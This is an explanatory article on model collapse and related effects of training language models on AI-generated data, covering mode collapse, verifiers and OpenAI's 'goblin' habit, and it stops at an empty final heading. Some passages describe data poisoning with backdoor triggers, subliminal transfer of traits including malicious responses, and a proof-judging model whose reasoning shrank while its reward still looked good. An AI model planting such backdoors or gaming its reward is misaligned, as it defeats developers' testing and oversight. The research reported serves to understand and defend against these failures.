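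Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and, in the limit of large samples, for a broad class of other estimators. Their framework assumes that models train on newly generated data each round, that they all have the same target distribution, and that no one filters the data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) likewise reports that real data stabilizes retraining against drift when several models interact.

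Large language models are unlikely to end up training only on synthetic text while their developers keep collecting human text. The danger is probably greater in specialized fields. Wu and colleagues mention synthetic health records, which researchers use when privacy rules block access to real ones. Models that exchanged only such records could drift together, with no data from new patients to correct them.

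### How a small synthetic share can stop progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They studied supervised regression, in which a model learns to predict labels, and examined how synthetic data affects scaling laws, the regular patterns by which error falls as training data grows. In an example from their abstract, 1% of the training data is synthetic, and ever larger training sets stop improving performance. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the same line of work for a share of 0.1%.

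Such percentages are not thresholds. A smaller synthetic share reduces the error that more data can't remove, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose someone estimates an average from N measurements with standard deviation σ. The real measurements are right on average, but a share p of the data is synthetic and is off by an average of b. As N grows, the random error, σ/√N, shrinks towards zero, but the error from the synthetic data stays at p · b. If b is a tenth of σ and p is 1%, the two errors are equal at a million measurements, and more data helps little after that. At p = 0.1%, they are equal at 100 million measurements, and the remaining error is ten times smaller.

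This toy case assumes that the synthetic share stays constant as the dataset grows and that the synthetic source never improves. Turgeman and Tirer keep the first assumption but drop the second. Their synthetic data comes from a model that retrains on the growing pool, so its errors shrink as the estimate improves, and even a small constant share of real data is eventually enough for the estimate to converge to the truth.

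Real training data probably has some of both. A web page that a 2023 chatbot wrote will still have the same mistakes in ten years, and if many old models shared a bias, adding more of their text would not average it out. But developers who generate synthetic data on purpose can use their newest model and throw the older material away. They can also give doubtful data less weight or filter it out.

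Dohmatob and colleagues also found, in theory and in experiments, that larger models can make collapse worse. But their theory suggests that larger models may reduce the damage, though not eliminate it, beyond the interpolation threshold, which is roughly the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states without this qualification that larger generative models are more prone to amplify collapse.

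### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Much of the apparent conflict comes from researchers using "model collapse" to mean different things. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers and sorted them into three families.

| What the definition looks at | A model has collapsed if |
|---|---|
| Test loss | it rises rapidly and severely; or it rises at all compared with training on real data alone; or it grows without limit over generations |
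| Shape of the distribution | its variance shrinks towards zero; or clusters in the real data vanish or blur together; or the real tail disappears; or the model produces things that lie outside the real data |
| Scaling | more data no longer improves the model in the way that more real data would |

In the regression model, the error under accumulation never exceeds 1.645c, so accumulation avoids collapse if the term means unlimited growth in error, but not if it means any rise. Wu and colleagues use a stricter standard, comparing the error with that from an equal amount of natural data. A model with 15 times this benchmark error has surely collapsed by that standard. Dohmatob and colleagues' result belongs in the scaling row, and none of these findings contradicts the others.

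Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues had run a version of their face-generation experiment in which synthetic images accumulated alongside the real ones. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the overall statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Lower is better, and Alemohammad and colleagues treated any rise as a failure, so they concluded that the model had collapsed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reserved the word "collapse" for unlimited growth in the distance, so they read the plateau as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. Both teams accepted the numbers, and the doubling would matter to anyone who wanted to use the generator, whichever definition they preferred.

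Schaeffer and colleagues found similar shifts within individual papers. In the 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' language-model experiment, perplexity rose at first and then settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this is not collapse if the word means unlimited error or vanishing tails, but it does count as collapse because later generations produced strange text that the original model never would have.

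They also rate each study by how closely it matches the way leading developers pretrain models, with growing compute, improving data quality and datasets that add new material to old. On this basis they conclude that several of the best-known collapse scenarios are readily avoidable. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the paper for 2026 under a more pointed title, *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse*. They seem largely right that discarding old data is unrealistic, since developers have little reason to delete their archives. But some of them also wrote the main papers in favor of accumulation, so their assessment is not independent.

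### Why the tails may still be at risk

Schaeffer and colleagues make an exception for the tails of the distribution, where they see "very real threats". A model's average error can stay bounded while it loses the ability to handle unusual cases, as the disappearance of glasses from the faces in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' study suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the harm could fall mainly on marginalized groups, whose language and circumstances are rare in the data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports a similar argument that speakers of languages with little written material might see collapse earlier and more severely than others.

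The convergence theorems are of limited help here because they concern the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, or the weights of a regression. Every sample carries some information about those, but few carry any about a particular rare fact. Zhang and colleagues consider a training set of 128 examples, renewed each round with a fixed quota of fresh real data, in which a rare type makes up 5%. Even an entirely real set of this size would contain only six or seven examples of the rare type on average, and the number would vary a lot by chance.

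For this reason, they forecast the probability of losing the most typical examples of a rare type after a set number of rounds. They count a run as failed if the share of those examples is then below half its proper level. They allow for recovery along the way, because fresh real data can bring back something that an earlier model had lost. Recovery is impossible if there is no fresh data and the old data is gone.

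*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* claims that recovery from collapse is "nearly impossible". This may be true of a model that continues to train on its own output, but a developer that has kept its original data can train a new model on it. The developer cannot recover knowledge that people never wrote down because they relied on AI text, or human pages that disappeared before anyone archived them.

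### The record of frontier models

If AI text on the web were steadily damaging pretraining, the effect should have been visible in the test loss of successive frontier models. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that allow a rough check. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. The figures cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Before post-training, each model was tested on the same held-out text from the company's codebase.

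*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post from the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss per token. This loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The annual decline in perplexity went from about 2% to about 14%. Kaplan (2026) then published the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also shows loss falling over time.

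The cause of the acceleration is uncertain. The pseudonymous forum commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that the delayed gains then arrived together. If so, the recent pace may not last. This matters little for the question of collapse, because loss was already falling before the speed-up, while AI text was spreading quickly across the web.

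These figures are strong evidence against a severe or runaway rise in frontier models' average loss so far. They can't show whether synthetic data has made models slightly worse than they would otherwise have been, because that would require training the same models without it. They also don't show that training on unfiltered AI text is safe, since the developers choose and clean their data. The test text is narrow, and loss on one company's code is weak evidence of how well a model handles Welsh poetry, for example. If models wrote some of that code, part of the improvement could come from AI text being easier for other models to predict.

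Even on a broader test set, an average would conceal most damage to the tail. If the tail makes up a share q of the test tokens, then

average loss = (1 − q) · (loss on common text) + q · (loss on the tail)

Suppose q is 0.1% and a new model gives the correct tokens in the tail only a seventh of the probability they had before. The loss on the tail rises by ln 7, or about 1.95, but the average loss rises by only 0.002. General improvement would offset that rise in less than five days at OpenAI's pace since February 2026, or in about a month at the earlier pace.

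Average loss detects some kinds of failure very well. The penalty for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model that gave almost no probability to something common in the test set would score badly, so such a failure is unlikely if the average is falling. But material missing from the test set has no effect on the score.

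The loss curves also cover only pretraining. As Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which shapes how the finished assistant answers. A base model could give an unusual phrase the right probability, yet the assistant built from it might almost never use the phrase. To find out whether the tail is shrinking, a developer would have to choose rare material in advance, such as human-written text in a language with few speakers, and track both the loss on it and how often comparable material appears in the finished model's output.

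## Mode collapse, trait transmission and other effects mistaken for model collapse

A chatbot can sound repetitive even if its underlying model has lost nothing from the tails of its distribution. For example, the same character names keep appearing in short stories by different chatbots. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma models typically use Elara, while some others typically use Elias. Training on AI text, which readers often blame for such habits, is sometimes part of the cause, but several other processes produce similar symptoms, and the remedies differ.

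### Mode collapse after preference training

Mode collapse is narrow, repetitive output from a single model. Researchers first described it in an older kind of image generator, and in language models it often appears during post-training. Developers who train a model on preferences usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving it too far from the starting model. The best possible result of such training is a model with

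π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref(y | x) is the probability the starting model gave to answer y for prompt x, and r is the reward.

Suppose the starting model uses two synonyms equally often and 55% of people prefer the first. Under the usual model of preferences, the first word's reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. At β = 0.05, the trained model uses the first word about 55 times (e⁴) as often as the second, or 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that this training vastly overrepresents the majority's preference. The calculation assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so the skew does not come from sampling error. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the goal of maximizing average reward, which favors concentrating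 on whatever scores best.

The annotators who supply the preferences add to the effect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically favor familiar text. If familiarity adds α · ln π_ref to the reward, the formula above raises every starting probability to the power 1 + α/β before rescaling. If α equals β, three equally good options that started at 60%, 30% and 10% end up at about 78%, 20% and 2%.

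But preferences are not always the main cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked Olmo 3, an open model family with published copies from each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The preference stage uses direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

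| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference stage | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss came when the Think version was trained to imitate about 2.3 million reasoning examples, all written by two other models. This is training on synthetic data, so mode collapse can't be cleanly separated from the training loop here. Still, the loss took only one round and was partly reversible. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, and training it on examples from a wider range of sources restored a median 40% of what was lost.

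Some of the loss of variety was beneficial. On a set of Python exercises, 38% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, so most of it came from the model making fewer different mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained. In story writing, the final models used more varied wording than the base model, but their stories were much more alike in meaning. An AI judge preferred the final models' stories more than 97% of the time.

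Whether a model is too repetitive depends on how varied its answers ought to be. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with a target population using the collision ratio:

R = (chance that two of the model's answers match) / (chance that two of the population's answers match)

If people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three survey options, two people picked at random give the same answer with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If a model's answers split 90%, 8% and 2%, two of its answers match with probability 0.82, so R, the ratio of the second probability to the first, is about 2.1. An R above 1 indicates mode collapse, and an R below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than those of the people it is supposed to represent.

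Mode collapse is neither inevitable nor permanent. Three of the four small models tested on social surveys started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and fine-tuning on enough real survey answers brought all four close to 1. On programming problems, where programs were compared by similarity instead of exact match, some models started out too varied, and fine-tuning corrected them as well.

Measuring the collision ratio requires one model and a target population, while showing model collapse requires a series of model generations and, ideally, a parallel series trained on real data. The two effects can also worsen each other. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that reusing uniform outputs as training data can lead to model collapse, much as biased sampling did in Alemohammad and colleagues' image experiments.

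### Catastrophic forgetting and data poisoning

In catastrophic forgetting, training on a new task overwrites what a model learned from an earlier one. Both tasks use the same parameters, so if the new data contains nothing from the old task, training can change them in ways that make the model worse at it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* associates forgetting mainly with classifiers, but the mechanism isn't specific to them. A chatbot fine-tuned for months on legal contracts could get worse at chemistry even if people, not AI, wrote every contract.

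Researchers can test for forgetting by training a second copy of the model for the same time on human-written text about the same subjects. If that copy loses as much, the synthetic origin of the data isn't the cause. Mixing some of the old material back in is a standard remedy for forgetting, but it also helps against model collapse, so its success doesn't show which of the two caused the loss.

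Data poisoning requires an attacker, who plants training examples to produce a chosen fault. In one example from the survey, planted images make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. With a backdoor, the fault appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker picked, so a poisoned model can pass every ordinary test. If investigators find the planted examples and retrain without them, the fault should disappear. Model collapse usually has no such examples to remove, because each synthetic example may be acceptable by itself and the damage comes from what the whole set leaves out.

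### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from training data that shows no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining sequences. When they asked the student about its favorite animal, it also preferred owls.

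Blank and colleagues propose that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training the student to predict those numbers gives it a similar shift, which also changes what it says about animals. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Models built separately represent concepts differently, so a shift that explains one model's numbers does little to help another model predict them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

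Researchers dispute how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, and in 0.9% when the test used a different one.

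Blank and colleagues likewise saw traits transfer only with LoRA-style training. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service's method is not public, so the artifact explanation may not cover every case.

The transferred trait can be harmful. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026), student models gave malicious responses 29.55% of the time. Limiting movement along the relevant internal direction cut this to 6.45%, but this defense requires knowing which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) identifies the same weakness in other preventive methods.

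Subliminal learning resembles model collapse in that one model trains on another's output, but it takes a single round and adds a trait, whereas collapse loses information. Researchers can test it by repeating the experiment with a teacher that has the same trait but a different base model. If the student no longer picks up the trait, the signal was probably specific to the original pair of models. Training another student on numbers from a neutral teacher shows how much the fine-tuning alone changed.

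### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

A harder case to classify began in November 2025, when users complained that OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The company started checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, though this did not look alarming at the time.

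With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more frequent, and OpenAI found most of them in responses from Nerdy, a personality ChatGPT users could choose, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its average response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response elsewhere. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

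The prompt alone might explain some of that, since goblins are a fairly natural result of asking for whimsy. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. This figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

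OpenAI had applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt. Yet during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion. If goblins went from 1 in 100 answers to 4 in 100 with the prompt, for instance, they might have gone from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, and described a loop that could strengthen it:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
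2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. Reinforcement learning makes similar answers more likely, so the word appears more often in rollouts, the answers a model produces during training.
4. Developers reuse some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate their wording.
5. The model becomes more likely to use the word, and the next batch of rollouts contains more of it.

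The fourth step is the most relevant to model collapse because it turns the model's output into training data. Imitation also copies the whole answer, including any part unrelated to its high score. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI doesn't give a figure for how much of the habit came from this reuse and how much spread directly during reinforcement learning.

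In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models to say "goblin" under one system prompt and then tested them under others. A version of Qwen3-4B trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When the training prompt was one called Playful Mentor, the gap was about 62 percentage points. In these experiments, the habit spread more widely when the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default personality.

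Earlier training could also make the habit spread beyond one prompt. When the researchers first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt and then trained it again under another prompt, the average gap between that prompt and the rest shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. A playful personality's habit may therefore spread little by itself but much more once goblins have entered the model's general training, which fits OpenAI's emphasis on reuse. However, Zhao and colleagues used far smaller models than OpenAI and taught the habit by imitation, while OpenAI's began with a reward.

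### Whether the goblins count as model collapse

The goblin metaphors don't count as model collapse under most of the eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues collected. OpenAI says the habit developed gradually, without the drop in an evaluation score or the spike in a training metric that usually reveals a bug, so a severe rise in test loss is unlikely. Its account contains no evidence of error growing without limit, shrinking variance, merged or missing categories, or new data losing its value. A rare word also became more common, which is the opposite of rare data disappearing, although goblins may have displaced other metaphors.

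The case probably meets the strictest definition, under which any rise in test loss counts, but almost any verbal habit would too. If people use the word "goblin" once in 100,000 words and a model makes it 2.75 times as likely, the model's average loss on human text rises by about 0.000007 per word, which is far too little to detect.

The goblin case comes closer to meeting the definition that covers output outside the real data. On a strict reading it also fails this definition, because people do write about goblins and could have written the sentences. It meets the definition only if we read it generously, so that it includes familiar words in contexts where people would hardly ever use them.

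The goblins fit the part of Shumailov and colleagues' definition of model collapse about polluted training data, because rollouts full of references to creatures ended up in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning set. But a poorly targeted reward started the habit, and reusing the rollouts amplified it. It also isn't clearly mode collapse, because OpenAI published no measure of the overall variety of the model's outputs.

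Model collapse without a reward looks quite different. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a series of image models, each only on its predecessor's pictures. Early models produced new images, while later ones could only copy those in their training sets. The entropy of those sets, a measure of how spread out the pictures were, fell from one generation to the next. A comparable test for the goblins would reuse a model's answers over several generations with the Nerdy reward switched off. If mentions of the creatures then stopped increasing, the reward was driving the loop.

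### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. A filter that is too broad can do its own damage by deleting legitimate uses of rare words. OpenAI found, for example, that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

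GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to bring up goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer called this a "band aid solution" that left the root cause alone. That criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, because the habit remained in its parameters, but less so for later models, because OpenAI had also changed the reward and the data.

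People noticed the symptom at every stage: users of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, the safety researcher who asked for mentions of goblins to be counted, and the employees who tested GPT-5.5. Codex helped find the cause after people told it which words to look for, and anyone with access to the training records could check its answer by comparing the scores.

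## Verification and provenance: selecting synthetic data from outside the model

When OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data, it chose which of its models' answers a later model would learn from. Developers often generate far more synthetic data than they need and train only on what passes a check. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores the data, such as a test, a proof checker, a person or another model. It can bring information the model lacks into a training loop. Developers can also select text by provenance, meaning where it came from, and try to keep AI text out whatever its quality.

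### How selection changes the training data

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe a verifier by its acceptance function r(x, c), the probability that it accepts answer c to prompt x. If the model gives that answer with probability p(c | x), the accepted answers have the distribution

q(c | x) = p(c | x) · r(x, c) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of p · r over all possible answers, which is also the overall acceptance rate. Dividing by Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

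Suppose a model gives three different answers to a math problem, and each new model copies the accepted data exactly.

| Answer | Model's share | Chance of acceptance | Product | Next model's share | Share after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 90% | 0.18 | 50% | 99% |
| Sign error | 50% | 30% | 0.15 | 42% | 1% |
| Nonsense | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 8% | under 0.01% |

The correct answer soon dominates even though this verifier makes many mistakes. Each round multiplies each answer's share by its acceptance rate r, so after n rounds the shares are proportional to p · rⁿ, where p is the starting share. The answer with the highest r eventually takes almost the entire share. If the verifier accepted the sign error 90% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time, the sign error would have a 99.8% share after five rounds.

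Selection has limits under this formula. If r is the same for every answer, as can happen when a model judges its own output, it cancels out and the loop behaves as if it had no filter. An answer that the model never gives stays at zero. Two answers with equal r keep the same ratio on average, but chance can still eliminate the rarer one. For example, a proof checker accepts both a common and a rare proof of the same theorem, so it does nothing to preserve the rare one.

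### Finding the good answers

A model may produce good answers without being able to pick them out. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on 200,000 examples to compute eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterizes a matrix. They had it produce 50 candidate answers for each matrix. The model's most probable candidate was within 1% of the truth for 19.2% of matrices, but at least one of the 50 was that accurate for 60.4%. An outside check could therefore find an accurate answer for about three times as many matrices.

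Their theory covers yes-or-no labels. Suppose the generator gets a share e of them wrong, and the verifier keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Correct labels are the majority of those kept if (1 − e) · φ > e · ψ, or

e < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept labels is always right if the generator's error rate is below this breakdown point and always wrong if it is above. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 75%, so the labels it keeps could train an accurate classifier even if the generator is wrong 70% of the time.

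Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the eigenvalue task. Training on ten million unchecked synthetic examples, 50 times the size of the generator's training set, produced a model worse than the generator, while perfect checking nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model began to beat the generator at a breakdown point of about 65%, equivalent to a verifier that passes every correct answer and roughly 54% of wrong ones. Feng and colleagues describe 65% as close to the generator's error rate, but the rate in their table is about 80%. The formula was therefore too strict here, probably because wrong eigenvalues can differ from one another, whereas a yes-or-no question has only one possible wrong answer.

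They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 on an eighth of a news-summary dataset and had it summarize all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Training on these gave a better model than training on the full human dataset. But this verifier relied on the human summaries, so real data still influenced the training, and they judged the final model by the same word-overlap score. Using the newer Llama-3 as the verifier worked about as well as picking summaries at random, although Llama-3 was the better summarizer. Skill at a task evidently doesn't guarantee skill at judging another model's attempts. Developers can check a verifier before training by estimating φ and ψ on a sample with known answers.

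### Where repeated selection ends

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens over many rounds when the verifier is somewhat wrong. They used linear regression with true weights θ*. The verifier has an estimate of the weights, θ_c, and accepts a synthetic example if the example's label is close enough to what θ_c predicts. It returns only yes or no.

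The first theorem concerns a single round. Filtering removes some of the random error the model inherited from its limited real data, but adds bias if θ_c differs from θ*. A round helps if it removes more error than it adds and enough synthetic examples pass the filter.

The second theorem follows the weights θ_k over k rounds:

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^{2k} · E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling noise, with 0 < ρ < 1

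If the number of accepted examples grows without limit from round to round, the noise vanishes and the model converges on θ_c, the verifier's estimate of the weights, whether or not that estimate is correct.

In a simple example without noise, a single weight has a true value of 10, the verifier is centered on 11 and the estimate starts at 8. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance between the estimate and the verifier's value, so the estimate after k rounds is 11 − 3 · 0.8^k. Its error falls from 2 to about 0.02 by round five, so a test that stopped there would show steady improvement. With more rounds, the error rises to 0.68 by round ten and approaches 1.

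In the long run, the model improves only if the verifier's error is smaller than the model's original error. The same verifier could therefore help a model trained on very little data and harm one trained on a lot. A stricter verifier only makes the model converge to θ_c faster.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on only 500 real handwritten digits. A verifier trained on 60,000 real digits kept the most realistic tenth of the generator's output in each round. After 40 rounds the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 digits. Without the verifier, quality deteriorated badly. The improvement evidently came from the verifier, which was trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and with some, quality declined.

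Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, assume an unbiased verifier that accepts an answer if it lies within δ of the exact truth. Even then, stricter checking isn't always better, because the result also depends on how much the model's answers vary. Suppose the model's answer to a question is off by e on average, and random noise with standard deviation s spreads its attempts around that value. If s is much larger than both δ and e, the accepted answers are spread almost evenly across the window around the truth, with a slight lean towards the model's error. Their average error is about

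e · δ² / (3s²)

When δ is half of s, this is roughly a twelfth of the original error. But if s is small, the model keeps giving nearly the same wrong answer and the verifier keeps rejecting it. Most of the accepted data then comes from questions the model already answers well, so the model can learn little from it.

Too much noise also wastes effort, because fewer answers land in the window. When Sheen and Zhou tested the method on human ratings of how similar two sentences are, intermediate levels of noise and strictness worked best. The verifier in that test used human ratings that a developer could have trained on directly. They also prove that repeated rounds shrink the initial squared error by a constant factor each time, down to a floor that depends on the number of samples, when the check is tight relative to the noise and retraining updates every parameter. If retraining updates only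 some parameters, the others keep their errors, and tightening the check can eventually make predictions worse.

### Loops that people curate by preference

On the web, people often select AI output by taste. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, point to the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt. Users enlarge their favorite, and a dataset called JourneyDB collected the enlarged pictures. Ferbach and colleagues give each picture x an appeal score u(x) and assume that people choose among pictures with probabilities proportional to e^{u(x)}. If people choose from a large enough set, one round of training on their choices gives

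p_{t+1}(x) ∝ p_t(x) · e^{u(x)}

After t rounds the factor is e^{t · u(x)}, which is the previous section's formula for preference training with the penalty strength β equal to 1/t. Twenty rounds of curation would therefore skew the choice between that section's two synonyms as strongly as preference training with β = 0.05, without anyone building a reward model.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop trained only on curated output converges on only the most appealing outputs the original model could produce. In one experiment, they generated 50,000 small photographs per round and kept 2,500, favoring those that a classifier took for airplanes. Within ten rounds, the model produced almost nothing but airplanes. In another, they favored images that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. The classes still became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident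 about some than others. A criterion that sounds neutral can therefore favor particular kinds of content.

Real data counteracts this. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed roughly even while the average score still rose. Ferbach and colleagues' guarantee that the model stays close to the real data has a stricter condition. The synthetic share must be below 1/K, where K is the number of pictures to choose from, so with four pictures it must be less than a quarter.

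People's tastes may also shift towards what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this shift to the model. When simulated users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes went from about 10% of images to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats became dominant when users initially preferred cats. But preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so these runs mainly show the effect of curation. With 90% real data, the classes stayed nearly even whichever class users initially preferred.

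The choice of real data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. A training mix that was half real, with all classes equally represented, left all four below that level. A mix that was only a third real met the target because the real images came disproportionately from those four classes.

Adding a limited amount of real data may not be enough if some curators are malicious, according to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025). Selection by honest curators can also undo the benefit of keeping old data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* considers institutions such as hospitals, which may have to judge synthetic records against their own patients because privacy rules prevent them from pooling data. Its Gaussian model keeps the original data in the pool but adds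 only the synthetic samples closest to a favored point each round. The variance still shrinks to zero because the narrow new batches gradually outweigh the original data. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes a shared reference that several institutions build without exchanging their records.

### Strong and weak verifiers

A loop moves towards whatever its verifier accepts, so the outcome depends on how well acceptance matches what the developer wants. Formal proofs are the best case because a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. If a proof passes, people don't have to trust the model that wrote it, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind.

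Even Lean checks only whether a proof is valid. It accepts a proof of a trivial theorem as readily as a proof of a deep one, so if a model also proposed the theorems, training on everything Lean accepted could shift the model towards easy ones.

A model that judges proofs in ordinary language is a much weaker verifier. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports 76.8% accuracy for one such judge. If it is equally accurate on valid and invalid proofs, and one in ten of the proofs it receives is valid, then only about 27% of the proofs it accepts are valid. Such a judge is also hard to train. In one training setup, its written reasoning shrank almost to nothing while its reward still looked good.

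Checks on final answers let through solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows with Bayes' theorem that this matters most on problems the model rarely solves. If a checker passes every sound solution and 2% of faulty ones, faulty solutions make up about 2% of those accepted when the model solves the problem half the time, but 66% when it succeeds one time in a hundred. On the harder problem, drawing more samples raises the chance of accepting at least one faulty solution from about 2% with one attempt to about 86% with 100.

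Passing a test shows only that code works on the inputs someone chose, and simpler checks show even less. Song and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned code models on their own programs, using filters such as whether a program compiled and met fixed quality rules. The filters kept the code valid, which is what they checked for, and sometimes slowed the decline in benchmark scores, but the scores still fell below their starting level.

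Taste has no agreed standard, so a single score has to represent conflicting preferences. Safety is hard to verify because the worst cases are rare, and harm may appear only after someone acts on an answer. Factual claims are true or false, but a verifier has to check them against sources that may be outdated, wrong or incomplete on obscure subjects. In all three areas, the acceptance function is largely someone's judgment, and Yi and colleagues' result suggests that repeated training will reproduce that judgment's errors as well as its insights.

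### Watermarks, detectors and archives

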